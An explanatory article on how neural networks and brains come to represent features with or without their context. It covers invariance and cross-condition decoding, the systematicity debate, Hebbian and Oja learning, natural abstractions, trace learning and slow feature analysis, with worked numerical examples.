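# Context-free and context-bound features in learned neural representations

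## What it means for a feature to be free of context

In research on brains and artificial neural networks, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activity, such as the slant of an edge, the presence of a face or the subject of a sentence. The context of a feature is whatever accompanies it on a given occasion, such as the background of a picture, the current task or the earlier text. Networks learn from examples in which features and context appear together, so a network may come to represent a feature alone or combined with some of its usual context.

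Suppose a network is trained to sort photographs into "cow" and "no cow", and that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, while none of the other photographs contains grass. The network soon sorts such photographs without error, but it may have learned the shape of a cow, green texture, or a weighted sum of the two. More photographs of the same sort cannot show which rule it learned, because all of these rules give the same answers on them. A photograph of a cow on a beach can, because the shape rule gives "cow", the texture rule gives "no cow", and the weighted sum gives an answer that depends on its weights.

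A neural network consists of units, each holding a number called its activation. A unit multiplies its incoming activations by connection weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The activations of a group of units form a vector r, which is a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A direction in this space is a pattern of activity across units, and a feature can correspond to a direction without any single unit representing it. A linear readout recovers the feature by giving each unit a weight, computing w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … and comparing the result with a threshold. Later units compute a similar weighted sum, so they can use any feature that a linear readout can recover.

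Networks usually learn these weights by gradient descent. A program measures the error on some examples, calculates which small change to each weight would lower it, makes those changes and repeats the process. Two properties are correlated when one helps to predict the other. Cow and grass are perfectly correlated in the training photographs, so a readout of either one brings the error to zero, and reducing the error does not by itself lead the network to use the cow rather than the grass.

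### Same response, same readout, same effect

Researchers who call a feature context-free may mean any of three things. The first is that the response is the same everywhere, so that the same cow evokes the same activity on grass, on sand and in a lorry. The second is that a single set of readout weights with a single threshold picks out the cows in every place, even if the activity differs. The third is that the activity has the same effect everywhere on what the network does, such as the label it gives or the action it takes. An identical response guarantees an identical readout, but a shared readout does not require an identical response, since activity can vary with the background in ways that the readout weights ignore. Neither guarantees the same effect, because later layers may use the activity in one context and disregard it in another.

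Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, offer measures for much of this. They write s for the feature of interest, n for the other features (context among them) and r for the neural response. Two quantities from information theory do the work. The entropy H(s) is the uncertainty about s before anyone looks at the response, and the mutual information I(s;r) is the amount of that uncertainty which r removes. A vertical bar means "given". From these they define:

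- sensitivity, I(s;r)/H(s), which reaches 1 when r reveals s without error;
- specificity, I(s;r)/H(r), which reaches 1 when s accounts for everything that varies in r;
- invariance, 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), which reaches 1 when n makes no further difference to r once s is fixed;
- functionality, the use that the rest of the brain makes of r, for which they give no such ratio because use is a matter of cause and effect.

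Invariance corresponds to the claim about the response. Under invariance, r can still be related to n. A perfect cow detector will be more active in meadows than in kitchens, because cows are more common in meadows. It is invariant if, given whether a cow is present, the meadow does not change its response.

Their own example is an experimenter who looks for a neural response to ripeness using a variety of apple in which red ones tend to be ripe and green ones do not. A response to colour will then look like a response to ripeness. The remedy is to use a variety that may be green when ripe, and to measure sensitivity to ripeness within each colour as I(s;r|n)/H(s|n). This measure is undefined for the cow network. Grass predicts cow perfectly in its photographs, so H(s|n) is zero and the ratio is zero over zero. No analysis of the training set can separate the two properties, because that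 requires a photograph that shows one without the other.

In real brains, a feature can be read out regardless of context even when the responses of single neurons depend on context. Single neurons in the primary visual cortex change their activity with both the contrast and the orientation of a striped pattern, yet Pohl and colleagues report from earlier recordings that a decoder can read the orientation from the whole population whatever the contrast. Number is a harder case. Neurons in the parietal cortex respond to how many items a display contains, but in one imaging experiment the number that a patch of cortex preferred depended on the size of the items. The cortex may therefore represent a blend of number and size. To reconcile the findings, Pohl and colleagues suggest that the cortex might represent this blend by default and number on its own when the task calls for it, so a failure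 of invariance need not be a defect in the code.

Showing that a feature has an effect requires intervention, because a brain area can carry information that nothing uses. For example, activity carrying information about ripeness can spill over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the behaviour. In one intervention, experimenters stimulated motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys, and the animals' reports of motion shifted towards the direction those neurons preferred.

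### Training a decoder in one context and testing it in another

The claim about the readout has its own test, cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), which neuroscientists devised for brain recordings. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* defines it as the accuracy of a linear decoder on conditions excluded from its training. Ordinary cross-validation also holds back some trials, but from the same conditions as the training trials, so it shows only that the decoder is robust to noise. *Adaptation shapes the representational geometry in mouse V1* measures CCGP by training a decoder to tell two orientations apart in recordings of a mouse standing still, then testing it on recordings of the mouse running. *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts* applies the measure to the hidden units of an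 artificial network, but there the decoder reads the context while the stimulus changes. Which variable counts as the "feature" and which as the "context" therefore depends on which one wants to read and which one wants to ignore.

A toy case with two units shows what the scores mean. In context A, one object produces the activity r = (1, 0) and another produces r = (−1, 0). A decoder trained in A learns the weights w = (1, 0) with a threshold of zero. The same decoder is then tested in context B without retraining. If the two objects again produce (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the code is parallel and the decoder scores 100%. If they produce (0, 1) and (0, −1), the code is orthogonal and w·r is zero for both objects, so the decoder scores 50%, which is chance. If they produce (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the code is reversed and the decoder scores 0%.

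The table below lists these outcomes alongside the measures of Pohl and colleagues, for equal numbers of trials with each object in each context. It adds a parallel code in which the second unit also signals context B.

| Code in B | First object | Second object | CCGP | Sensitivity, A and B pooled | Invariance to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel, plus a context signal | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 100% | 1 | 0 |
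| Orthogonal | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0% | 0 | 0 |

(The invariance of 1 in the first row supposes a trace of noise; with none at all, the formula divides zero by zero.)

The two middle rows have the same sensitivity and invariance. In both, an observer with unlimited means could recover the object and the context without error, so information-theoretic measures cannot distinguish them. CCGP can, because it depends on where in the space a fixed decoder must read out the object. Ordinary cross-validation would also miss the difference, because a decoder trained on both contexts at once could use w = (1, 1) for the orthogonal code and score 100%. In the reversed code, activity identifies the object perfectly within either context, but someone who pooled the data from both would conclude that it carries no information about the object.

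Real codes seldom fall exactly on these points. With noise in the activity, the score falls as the angle between the two directions grows. If the noise along the decoder's axis is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, a parallel code scores 98%, a code turned by 60 degrees 84%, an orthogonal one 50%, one turned by 120 degrees 16% and a reversed one 2%. A score of 50% can also occur when the code is parallel but the threshold is wrong. For example, if context B leaves the direction alone but adds 3 to the first unit for every object, the activities become (4, 0) and (2, 0). Both are above the threshold, so the decoder gives the same answer to both. Detecting this requires looking at the activity itself.

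Two neural codes can lie nearly at right angles and still be related. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, recorded 726 neurons in the hippocampus while 21 participants used a joystick to steer an avatar in pursuit of fleeing prey. The ten directions that captured 70.7% of the variation in the participants' maps of their own position captured only 12.4% of the variation in their maps of the prey's position. Even so, a fixed linear transformation predicted part of one map from the other. The maps were distinct enough to separate self from prey, but their geometry was similar enough that linear decoders trained on the position of one agent, avatar or prey, transferred to others.

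### Fodor and Pylyshyn against Smolensky

In the late 1980s cognitive scientists disagreed over the same question, asked about thoughts instead of photographs. Connectionists proposed to model the mind as a network of simple units. Their classical opponents held that the mind operates on structured symbols, as a computer program does. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued the classical case from what they called systematicity: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, but someone who speaks the language can understand both. The natural explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts.

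Besides being shared, parts must contribute roughly the same meaning to every whole they appear in. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this the principle of compositionality and support it with examples of inference. "Brown cow" entails "brown" only if "brown" means the same beside a noun as it does alone. Similarly, if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, provided that "slower than" names the same relation each time.

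They also explain the obvious exceptions. "Kick the bucket" is an idiom, so knowing its words is little help in understanding it. "Chicken" is an animal in "feed the chicken" and a food in "chicken to eat", but they take the word to be ambiguous, with the context selecting one of two existing meanings. If the context could create the animal meaning, "feed the veal" should make sense too. "Good", on their account, has a single meaning with a blank that the noun fills, so a good book answers to our interest in books and a good rest to our interest in rest. They object more strongly to a connectionist proposal that gives John-as-lover and John-as-beloved separate atomic features. Nothing would then relate the two, and a mind built this way could be able to think of John as lover but not as beloved, or the reverse. In the toy case, this would mean that John has orthogonal codes in the two roles.

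Smolensky (1988), in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, denied that the parts of a representation have to be the same in every context. His example uses a method that Pylyshyn suggested in a 1984 debate for finding a network's representation of coffee, which is to take its representation of a cup with coffee and subtract that of a cup without coffee. Smolensky imagines units for properties such as hot liquid, burnt odour, brown liquid with curved sides and brown liquid touching porcelain. The subtraction removes the upright container with a handle, and the remaining pattern represents coffee as it is in a cup. The same subtraction for a can, a tree or a man with coffee leaves a quite different pattern. On Smolensky's view, these patterns share a family resemblance, which is enough for the network to treat them alike where necessary. Unlike a symbol, whose context is the other symbols around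 it, a connectionist constituent has its context inside it, in the activities of its units.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that similar meanings alone do not make an inference valid. Their example infers that turtles are slower than Ferraris from the premises "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris." If "slower than" has merely similar meanings in the two premises, we need to specify what kind of similarity makes the conclusion follow. Requiring both relations to be transitive is not enough. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" do not imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

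Fodor and Pylyshyn expect abilities to come in families, in animals as well as people: a creature that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle should be able to learn the reverse. For animals, they treat this as an empirical claim that they expect to hold in general, with exceptions in special cases such as the outline of a predator. Smolensky expects constituents to be only approximately the same across contexts, so transfer should be graded and work better between similar settings. Part of the representation would belong to the combination rather than to either constituent, such as the liquid touching porcelain. Translating this difference into CCGP, with a parallel code for the classical view and a tilted one for Smolensky's, is fair to Smolensky, whose constituents are patterns of activity. It is less fair to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they allow that a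 network of neurons might implement a classical system. A decoder that fails to transfer between contexts would count against them only if it were reading at the level where the symbols are.

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky showed how a network could hold structured representations. Each unit multiplies one feature of a role by one feature of whatever fills that role, and the network adds up the results for all the roles. Let John be (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and that of beloved (1, −1). Then John as lover is (1, 1, 2, 2), and the girl as beloved is (3, −3, 1, −1). Their sum, (4, −2, 3, 1), represents John loving the girl. Averaging the first two numbers and then the last two gives (1, 2), which is John, the lover. Flipping the sign of the second number in each pair before averaging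 gives (3, 1), which is the girl, the beloved.

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that parts of this kind explain nothing. They argued that a classical symbol is present whenever the structure containing it is present, so it can have effects. In (4, −2, 3, 1), no unit or set of units represents John as lover. Only the sum is active, and the vectors that were added to produce it exist only in the theorist's calculation. They also objected that a network with tensor products can be systematic but could as easily have been wired not to be, so it doesn't explain why minds have to be systematic. The first objection looks weaker than the second. A later unit with the weights (½, ½, 0, 0) will respond to John's first feature whoever he loves, which seems enough for that feature to count as a cause.

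Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, described Smolensky's vectors as encodings of classical trees but still rejected his solution. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) restated the challenge as a dilemma: a connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought offers no alternative to the classical view. Both parts of the dilemma concern what an architecture guarantees. A network that learns its weights may develop shared codes without such a guarantee, depending on its training examples and learning rule.

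## How learning from correlations extracts what inputs share

Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection in proportion to the joint activity of the two units it links. Unlike gradient descent, it doesn't need a target or an error to reduce. It uses only what is available at the two ends of the connection, which makes it a plausible first model of learning in the brain.

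Consider one neuron whose output is the weighted sum of its inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … Assume that each input averages zero, so that a positive value means more activity than usual. The plain Hebbian rule changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η xᵢ y,

where η is a small positive number, the learning rate.

### Runaway growth and linear decay

Under this rule, weights can grow without limit, even with a single input. For example, suppose the input alternates between +1 and −1, the weight starts at 1 and η is 0.1. The output always has the same sign as the input, so every step increases the weight by 10%. The weight reaches 117 after 50 steps and nearly 13,800 after 100. Adding more inputs does not solve the problem. Lecture slides from MIT show that the squared length of the weight vector changes at the rate 2ηy², which is never negative.

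The obvious remedy is to let every weight leak away in proportion to its size:

Δwᵢ = η (xᵢ y − ρ wᵢ),

where ρ is the rate of decay. If the weights change slowly compared with the inputs, the average change over many inputs is a good guide to where they will go. Since y is itself a sum over the inputs, xᵢy is the sum of the terms xᵢxⱼwⱼ. The average of xᵢxⱼ is one entry of the covariance matrix C, the table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. In vector form the average change is

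Δw = η (Cw − ρw),

and learning comes to rest when Cw = ρw.

Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually turns the vector as well as stretching it. A matrix's eigenvectors are the vectors it only stretches, and each one's eigenvalue, λ, is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector, so the top eigenvector, or first principal component, is the direction along which the inputs vary most. The resting weights satisfy Cw = ρw, so they must be an eigenvector of C.

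In *Hebbian Natural Abstractions*, Sam Nellessen and Jan Kirchner (2022) try to use Hebbian learning to explain why people arrive at the same concepts, such as "tree". They use linear decay in the mathematical part of the series and list stability among its advantages. This is wrong for a linear neuron, because its weights can settle at a nonzero value only if the decay rate ρ equals an eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix. The inputs fix those eigenvalues, and ρ is set separately, so there is no reason to expect a match.

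Splitting the weight vector into its components along the eigenvectors shows what happens instead. The component along the k-th eigenvector follows

aₖ(t) = aₖ(0) e^((λₖ − ρ)t),

with time measured so that one unit is 1/η inputs. MacKay and Miller found the same pattern in a related Hebbian rule, where each eigenvector component evolves independently and grows or decays exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 4. With ρ at 4.1, every component shrinks, and after 50 units of time the top one has fallen to 0.7% of its starting value. With ρ at 3.9, the top component is by then 148 times its starting value and still growing. Only at exactly 4 do the weights settle at a length other than zero, and that length depends on where they started.

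The series illustrates its claim with a simulation in which the weights explode under the plain rule and stay fairly steady under the rule with decay. The simulation runs for 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, which is only 25 units of time. Weights can look steady over such a short run because the decay rate ρ happens to be close to the top eigenvalue, or because they have already shrunk to nearly zero.

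The conclusion about direction still holds, however. The ratio of the top component to any other grows as e^((λ₁ − λₖ)t), which does not depend on ρ. The weights therefore turn towards the first principal component whether they are exploding or vanishing, but the rule has no way to keep their length stable.

### Oja's rule

Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, supplied one. He began with a neuron that makes a plain Hebbian step and then divides all its weights by their new length, which keeps the length at 1. His physiological reason was that the synapses of a neuron compete for limited resources, such as receptor molecules, membrane surface or energy. For a small learning rate the new length is approximately 1 + ηy². Dividing by this and dropping the terms in η² leaves

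Δwᵢ = η y (xᵢ − y wᵢ).

The first part is the Hebbian term. The second is a decay like the one above, except that its rate is y² instead of a constant, so it grows with the neuron's response. Each synapse's update depends on the other synapses only through y, which the whole neuron shares. Later work also uses the rule to train networks that select features by context.

Averaging as before gives Δw = η(Cw − (w·Cw)w), where w·Cw, the average of y², replaces ρ. The weight vector grows while its length is below 1, because the Hebbian term is larger than the decay, and shrinks while its length is above 1, because the decay is larger. At rest, w is an eigenvector of length 1, and w·Cw equals its eigenvalue without being set by hand.

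Every eigenvector of length 1 is a resting point, but only the one with the largest eigenvalue is stable. If the weights are at the second eigenvector and a fluctuation adds a small component along the first, that component grows at the rate λ₁ − λ₂. Oja states, as a theorem about the averaged equation, that the weights converge to the top eigenvector or its negative if the largest eigenvalue is unique and the starting weights are not exactly at right angles to its eigenvector. Converging to the negative only flips the sign of the output. The neuron learns from one input at a time, so its weights follow the averaged equation closely only if the learning rate gradually falls towards zero. With a small constant rate, they end up fluctuating around the same point.

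### Three inputs with a common signal

What this has to do with shared features is easiest to see in a small example. Three inputs each carry the same signal s plus a noise of their own:

x₁ = s + n₁, x₂ = s + n₂, x₃ = s + n₃.

The signal and the three noises are independent and each has variance 1. The signal-to-noise ratio, the variance due to the signal divided by the variance due to noise, is therefore 1 in every input. Each input has variance 2 and any two have covariance 1, so the covariance matrix has 2 along its diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Multiplying it by (1, 1, 1) gives (4, 4, 4), so (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. The other two eigenvalues are both 1, and their eigenvectors have weights that sum to zero, as in (1, −1, 0).

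Oja's rule therefore settles on a weight vector of length 1 with equal weights of about 0.58. Suppose the neuron starts with weights (1, 0, 0), so that only the first input drives it. The weights of the second and third inputs grow only because all three inputs contain s, so the second and third tend to be high when the output is high. With a learning rate of 0.01, the average weights after a hundred input vectors are about (0.63, 0.55, 0.55).

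The final output is 1.73s + 0.58(n₁ + n₂ + n₃). The signal contributes 1.73², or 3, to its variance, and the three noises contribute a third each, for a total of 1. The signal-to-noise ratio has risen from 1 to 3, the best that any weighted sum of these inputs can reach. It rises because the three copies of the signal always push the output in the same direction, while the noises often cancel. With a hundred such inputs, the ratio would be 100.

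This is a modest form of abstraction. Suppose the three inputs come from detectors for a cow's head, legs and tail, each disturbed by whatever is behind that part. If the three backgrounds are unrelated, the neuron's response depends on them less than any of its inputs does, though with three inputs a quarter of its variance still comes from the backgrounds. Grass behind all three parts would count as signal. Oja makes a similar point with a fixed pattern in symmetric noise. The weights converge to the pattern, so the neuron becomes a matched filter, tuned to what stays the same from one occasion to the next.

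The result depends on how the neuron limits its weights. Suppose it keeps their sum constant by subtracting the same amount from each after every Hebbian step. In this example, the average Hebbian change to a weight is η times the weight plus the sum of all the weights. That sum is the same for every synapse, so the subtraction removes it, along with all influence of the shared signal. Each weight's difference from the average weight then grows. If the weights must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, the largest ends at 1 and the others at 0. The neuron then responds to only one input, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.

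Hebb's rule is also sensitive to the mean of each input, as slides for a University of Edinburgh course note. Adding a constant 5 to the third input changes the learned weights to about (0.04, 0.04, 1.00), even though a constant carries no information. Subtracting each input's average before learning, so that every input averages zero, removes the problem.

A single neuron finds only one direction. Sanger (1989) extended the method to a layer of units, using a Hebbian rule that provably finds further eigenvectors of the inputs through local changes to synapses alone. Each unit learns from what remains of the input after subtracting what earlier units account for. In the three-input example, a second unit would represent only private noise, because its weights would sum to zero and the signal would cancel out. More generally, the units find directions in order of decreasing variance, which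 matches the degree of sharing only when the inputs are as evenly matched as these.

### Connections among the units

Cortical neurons also connect to one another within a layer. In the simplest treatment, the input from outside determines the activity of the units, and each connection between them follows

Δwᵢⱼ = η (xᵢ xⱼ − ρ wᵢⱼ).

Linear decay does work here, because the growth term no longer contains the weight. The average weight settles at Cᵢⱼ/ρ, so the connections become a copy of the covariance matrix divided by the decay rate. This requires outside input to dominate the activity during learning. If the connections contributed much of that activity, stronger weights would produce stronger correlations, and the earlier instability could return.

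In the example, three inputs drive three units joined by such connections, with ρ set to 8, and activity circulates until it settles. Activity in which all the units rise and fall together doubles in size, while activity in which one unit rises as another falls increases by a factor of only 1.14. The signal is entirely of the first kind and the noise is a mixture of both, so the signal-to-noise ratio in each unit rises from 1 to about 1.8. The series by Nellessen and Kirchner describes such a circuit as amplifying signals present in several streams and suppressing the others. In this linear version the suppression is only relative, since the private activity grows too. If ρ were 4 or below, the connections would be too strong for the circulating activity to settle.

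When a network's connections copy the covariance matrix, they also acquire the symmetries of the inputs. Suppose that the statistics of natural images stay the same when everything shifts a little to the right. Two edge detectors are then active together as often as the two detectors one step to their right, so Hebbian learning gives both pairs equally strong connections. Linde (2023), in *Does the Brain Infer Invariance Transformations from Graph Symmetries?*, proposes that the brain stores its knowledge of shifts, rotations and changes of size in such symmetries of its connections.

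Working with pairs is attractive because there are few of them. Thirty on-off detectors form only 435 pairs but have more than a billion joint patterns, far too many to estimate the probability of each. Any rearrangement of the detectors that preserves the probabilities of all the patterns also preserves those of the pairs. But a rearrangement can preserve the pair probabilities without preserving the pattern probabilities, so the connections may have symmetries that the world lacks. Linde expects such spurious symmetries to be rare because neighbouring detectors overlap and therefore have the strongest connections, so any symmetry must map neighbours to neighbours.

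His illustration is the letter H, once upright and once shifted and turned by 90 degrees. The two versions activate different detectors, but each set of detectors is connected to its surroundings in the same way. A network could learn those connections from other images and apply them to an H it had never received as input. Unlike the averaging neuron in the three-input example, which discards what varies, these detectors remain tied to their places, and the connections relate the code in one place to the code in another.

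The evidence that cortical connections follow correlations is fairly good. In natural images, edges along the same straight line correlate most strongly, and recordings from the primary visual cortex show that cells tuned to such edges are preferentially connected. Edges on a common circle correlate more weakly, and the only study of whether cells tuned to them are also preferentially connected had too little data to settle the question. In music, frequencies in simple ratios occur together, and tracers injected at one place in a cat's auditory cortex reached places tuned to harmonically related frequencies.

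The evidence for the symmetries themselves is weaker. Most of the image studies report correlations by relative position, which assumes, without testing, that shifting position makes no difference. Rotational symmetry is only approximate, since horizontal and vertical edges are more common than others. It is also unclear how a brain would use a symmetry stored in its connections. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding the symmetries of an arbitrary network, and Linde offers only a sketch, in which waves of activity carry a pattern across the cortex to detectors for the whole shape.

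### Natural abstractions and the scale of the sensors

If learning extracts what inputs share, different learners in the same world might end up with the same features. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a general claim of this kind, the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstraction*, a topic page on the discussion forum LessWrong, divides the hypothesis into two parts. The first is that the world abstracts well: for most systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, and these summaries, or abstractions, are the concepts people typically use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same abstractions. *Natural Abstractions* (Erik, Leon and Lawrence, 2023) separates the claim about minds from what it calls the redundant information hypothesis, a mathematical description of what the abstractions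 are.

Nellessen and Kirchner want to derive the hypothesis from neuroscience. They start by observing that people rarely misunderstand each other about trees, although nobody can define a tree precisely, and that each person forms the concept largely by looking at examples. They conclude that an AI that formed its concepts the same way might more easily understand what people mean by "tree" or "human values".

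Oja's theorem implies that two neurons whose inputs have the same covariance matrix will learn the same direction, up to sign, from almost any starting weights. But the matrix describes the inputs that a learner's sensors deliver, so two learners in the same world can have different matrices.

If the third of the same three inputs is scaled up to 3x₃, its signal and noise both triple, so it carries the same information as before. But the top eigenvalue is now 19.1, and the learned weights are about (0.18, 0.18, 0.97). The output is little more than a copy of the third input, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.25. This happens because the rule favours variance, whether it comes from a shared cause or from the scale of an input.

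One possible fix is to rescale every input to the same variance before learning. The table below shows the results with and without rescaling for this case and two others. In one, the third input has its original scale but its private noise has variance 5. In the other, the neuron receives ten identical copies of the third input.

| Third input | Learned weights | Signal-to-noise ratio | Ratio after equalising variances | Best possible ratio |
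|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tripled in scale | 0.18, 0.18, 0.97 | 1.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Noisier | 0.26, 0.26, 0.93 | 0.47 | 1.98 | 2.2 |
| Ten copies | 0.17, 0.17, 0.31 for each copy | 1.23 | 1.23 | 3 |

Without equalised variances, the noisy input does the most damage. The neuron gives it the most weight because it varies most, and the output is worse than the first input alone. Equalising the variances removes all of the effect of the change of scale and most of the effect of the noise. It does not help with the copies, because the third input's private noise now appears in ten channels, so the inputs share it. A learner with many visual inputs and one auditory input would have the same problem even if all its inputs had equal variance.

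Linde considers the related objection that the retina samples the centre of the visual field much more densely than the periphery, so shifting the image does not simply exchange one cell for another. He replies that later detectors may restore the lost regularity. The chance of finding an edge at a given place does not depend on how finely the eye samples that place, as long as the sampling is fine enough to show the edge, so learning should produce similar detectors throughout the visual field. This is reasonable for edges, but it assumes that learning responds to how often a pattern occurs, whereas Oja's rule responds to how much it varies.

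Another reply is that the objection affects this derivation but not the hypothesis. In every row of the table, a better choice of weights would recover the signal, with a ratio of 3 in three of the four rows. Wentworth later defined a hidden variable as a natural latent if the parts of a system are approximately independent once the variable is known and any single part is enough to recover it. Rescaling a part affects neither condition. The signal s meets the first condition exactly, since only private noise remains once s is known, but fails the second, because a single input accounts for only half the variance of s. Under Wentworth's theorem, agents with different models of the same data can translate the variable from one model into the other when both conditions hold.

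That answers the objection about scale, but different sensors also supply different data. This may not matter for some systems. Wentworth gives the example of a gas, whose chaotic motion soon erases all information that could help predict its future except its energy, volume and number of particles. An observer with different senses would find nothing else that helps. It is much less clear whether the same is true of trees. Harwood (2024) argues against the hypothesis in *Abstractions are not Natural*, and notes that his argument largely overlaps with an earlier post that calls natural abstractions observer-dependent.

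A commenter on Nellessen and Kirchner's introduction points to anthropological work associated with Brent Berlin, in which most preliterate cultures seem to have a word for "tree" but none for "plant" or "animal". This fits the idea that some categories are easier to arrive at than others. But people in all those cultures have the same kind of eyes, so their agreement can't show whether the category is common because of the trees themselves or because of how human eyes see them.

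## How closeness in time yields features that survive change

Oja's rule links inputs that are active at the same moment, but two views of one object may have no active inputs in common. Suppose four detectors for a vertical edge sit side by side on the retina, and an edge is in view half the time, equally often at each place, activating one detector at a time. A unit that responds equally to the edge wherever it appears needs equal weights from all four detectors. With a weight vector of length 1, that unit's output has a variance of 1/16, the lowest possible, while the output of a unit that subtracts one detector from another has a variance of 1/8. Once each input's average has been subtracted, Oja's rule finds the direction of greatest variance, so it settles on weights that differ between places.

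The four views are still related, because they follow one another. An edge at one place now will probably be at a neighbouring place a moment later, and a learning rule with a short memory can use this.

### The trace rule

Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, proposed such a rule. Each unit keeps a trace, a running average of its recent output:

ȳ(t) = (1 − δ) ȳ(t − 1) + δ y(t),

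where δ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller δ means a longer memory. The trace then takes the place of the output in a Hebbian rule with decay:

Δwᵢ = η ȳ (xᵢ − wᵢ).

Suppose δ is 0.5, η is 0.1 and the unit starts with the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), so that it responds to the edge only at the first detector. The edge now moves across the row from left to right:

1. At detector 1 the output is 1 and the trace rises to 0.5. No weight changes, because each weight already equals its input.
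2. At detector 2 the output is 0, but the trace is still 0.25. The second weight rises by 0.025 and the first falls by the same amount.
3. At detector 3 the trace is 0.125, and the third weight rises by about 0.013.
4. At detector 4 the trace is 0.063, and the fourth weight rises by about 0.006.

After one sweep the weights are about (0.957, 0.025, 0.012, 0.006). Without the trace they would not have changed, because the unit's output was zero except when the edge was at the first detector. If the edge sweeps in both directions equally often, and the trace fades between sweeps, the weights settle near (0.22, 0.28, 0.28, 0.22). The unit then responds almost equally wherever the edge is.

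The direction of movement matters. If the edge only moves from left to right, each detector gains weight from those before it and none from those after it, so weight shifts along the row until the fourth detector has all of it. Sprekeler, Michaelis and Wiskott (2007) point out in *Slowness* that the applications of the trace rule they discuss all used inputs whose statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time.

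Földiák applied this principle to a network that learned to ignore shifts in retinal position. He suggested that the same principle may shape the complex cells of the primary visual cortex, which respond to an edge of a given orientation over a range of positions. Such a unit must also remain selective for orientation. A vertical edge does not activate detectors for horizontal edges, so the weights from those detectors stay at zero, provided the trace has faded before a horizontal edge appears. If a horizontal edge follows immediately, the leftover trace links the two orientations.

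The rule also links an object to whatever accompanies it. Suppose the four detectors respond to a cow at four places, and a fifth responds to grass, which is present throughout every sweep and at no other time. The grass detector is active at every step, so its weight rises to 1, while the cow detectors' weights end at about a quarter each. The unit then responds about equally to a cow at any of the four places, but about four times as strongly to an empty meadow as to a cow on a beach.

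Realistic scenes are difficult for models of this family. In simulations, a network that had learned objects against a plain background could recognise them in clutter, but had difficulty learning new objects there. Masquelier (2007) proposed a variant that strengthens only the synapses between the most active cells, so that weak activity from the surroundings has less influence. In tests at the level of the primary visual cortex, its complex cells learned to pool simple cells with the same preferred orientation at slightly different positions. Rolls and Milward (2000) found that their model of the visual system worked better when the trace contained activity only from preceding views of the object, not the current one.

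### Slow feature analysis

The trace rule specifies how weights change, but not what the finished unit computes. In *Slow Feature Analysis*, Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002) started instead with a quantity to minimise. They reasoned that the light reaching one receptor changes quickly, even with a small eye movement, whereas the objects in view change over seconds. A function of the input that varies slowly is therefore likely to represent something about the objects. Some dictionary methods for language models share this assumption.

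The method looks for functions whose outputs y₁, y₂, … have the smallest possible mean squared rate of change,

Δ(y) = ⟨(dy/dt)²⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over time. Every output must have an average of zero and a variance of 1, and must be uncorrelated with the outputs before it. Without the condition on variance, a constant would be the slowest output of all. Without the condition on correlation, every output would be a copy of the first. Each function may use only the input at the present instant, because otherwise the method could produce a slow output simply by averaging over time.

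Slow quantities are often not weighted sums of the inputs, so the method first adds products of the inputs to the set of signals. For two inputs s₁ and s₂, these are s₁², s₂² and s₁s₂. Suppose a striped pattern drifts past two detectors, so that s₁ = A cos φ and s₂ = A sin φ, where A is the contrast and φ the position of the stripes. Both inputs oscillate as the pattern moves, but s₁² + s₂² = A², which changes only when the contrast does. The method then rescales and recombines the signals so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Finally, it computes the covariance matrix of their rates of change. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives the weights for the slowest output.

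Sine waves show what the method prefers. The signal y = √2 sin(ωt) has variance 1, and its rate of change is √2 ω cos(ωt), whose mean square is ω². Slowness is therefore the square of the frequency (measured here in radians per unit of time). Suppose a film contains three independent signals:

- the view of the object, at frequency 5, which scores 25;
- the identity of the object, at frequency 1, which scores 1;
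- a drift in the lighting, at frequency 0.2, which scores 0.04.

A mixture's score is the weighted average of its parts' scores, so an equal mixture of identity and lighting scores 0.52, and the slowest output is lighting alone. Identity comes second and view third. The method separates identity from view, as intended, but it ranks lighting, which is also context, ahead of identity. Retaining identity therefore requires keeping at least the first two outputs, and the method does not indicate which of them is identity.

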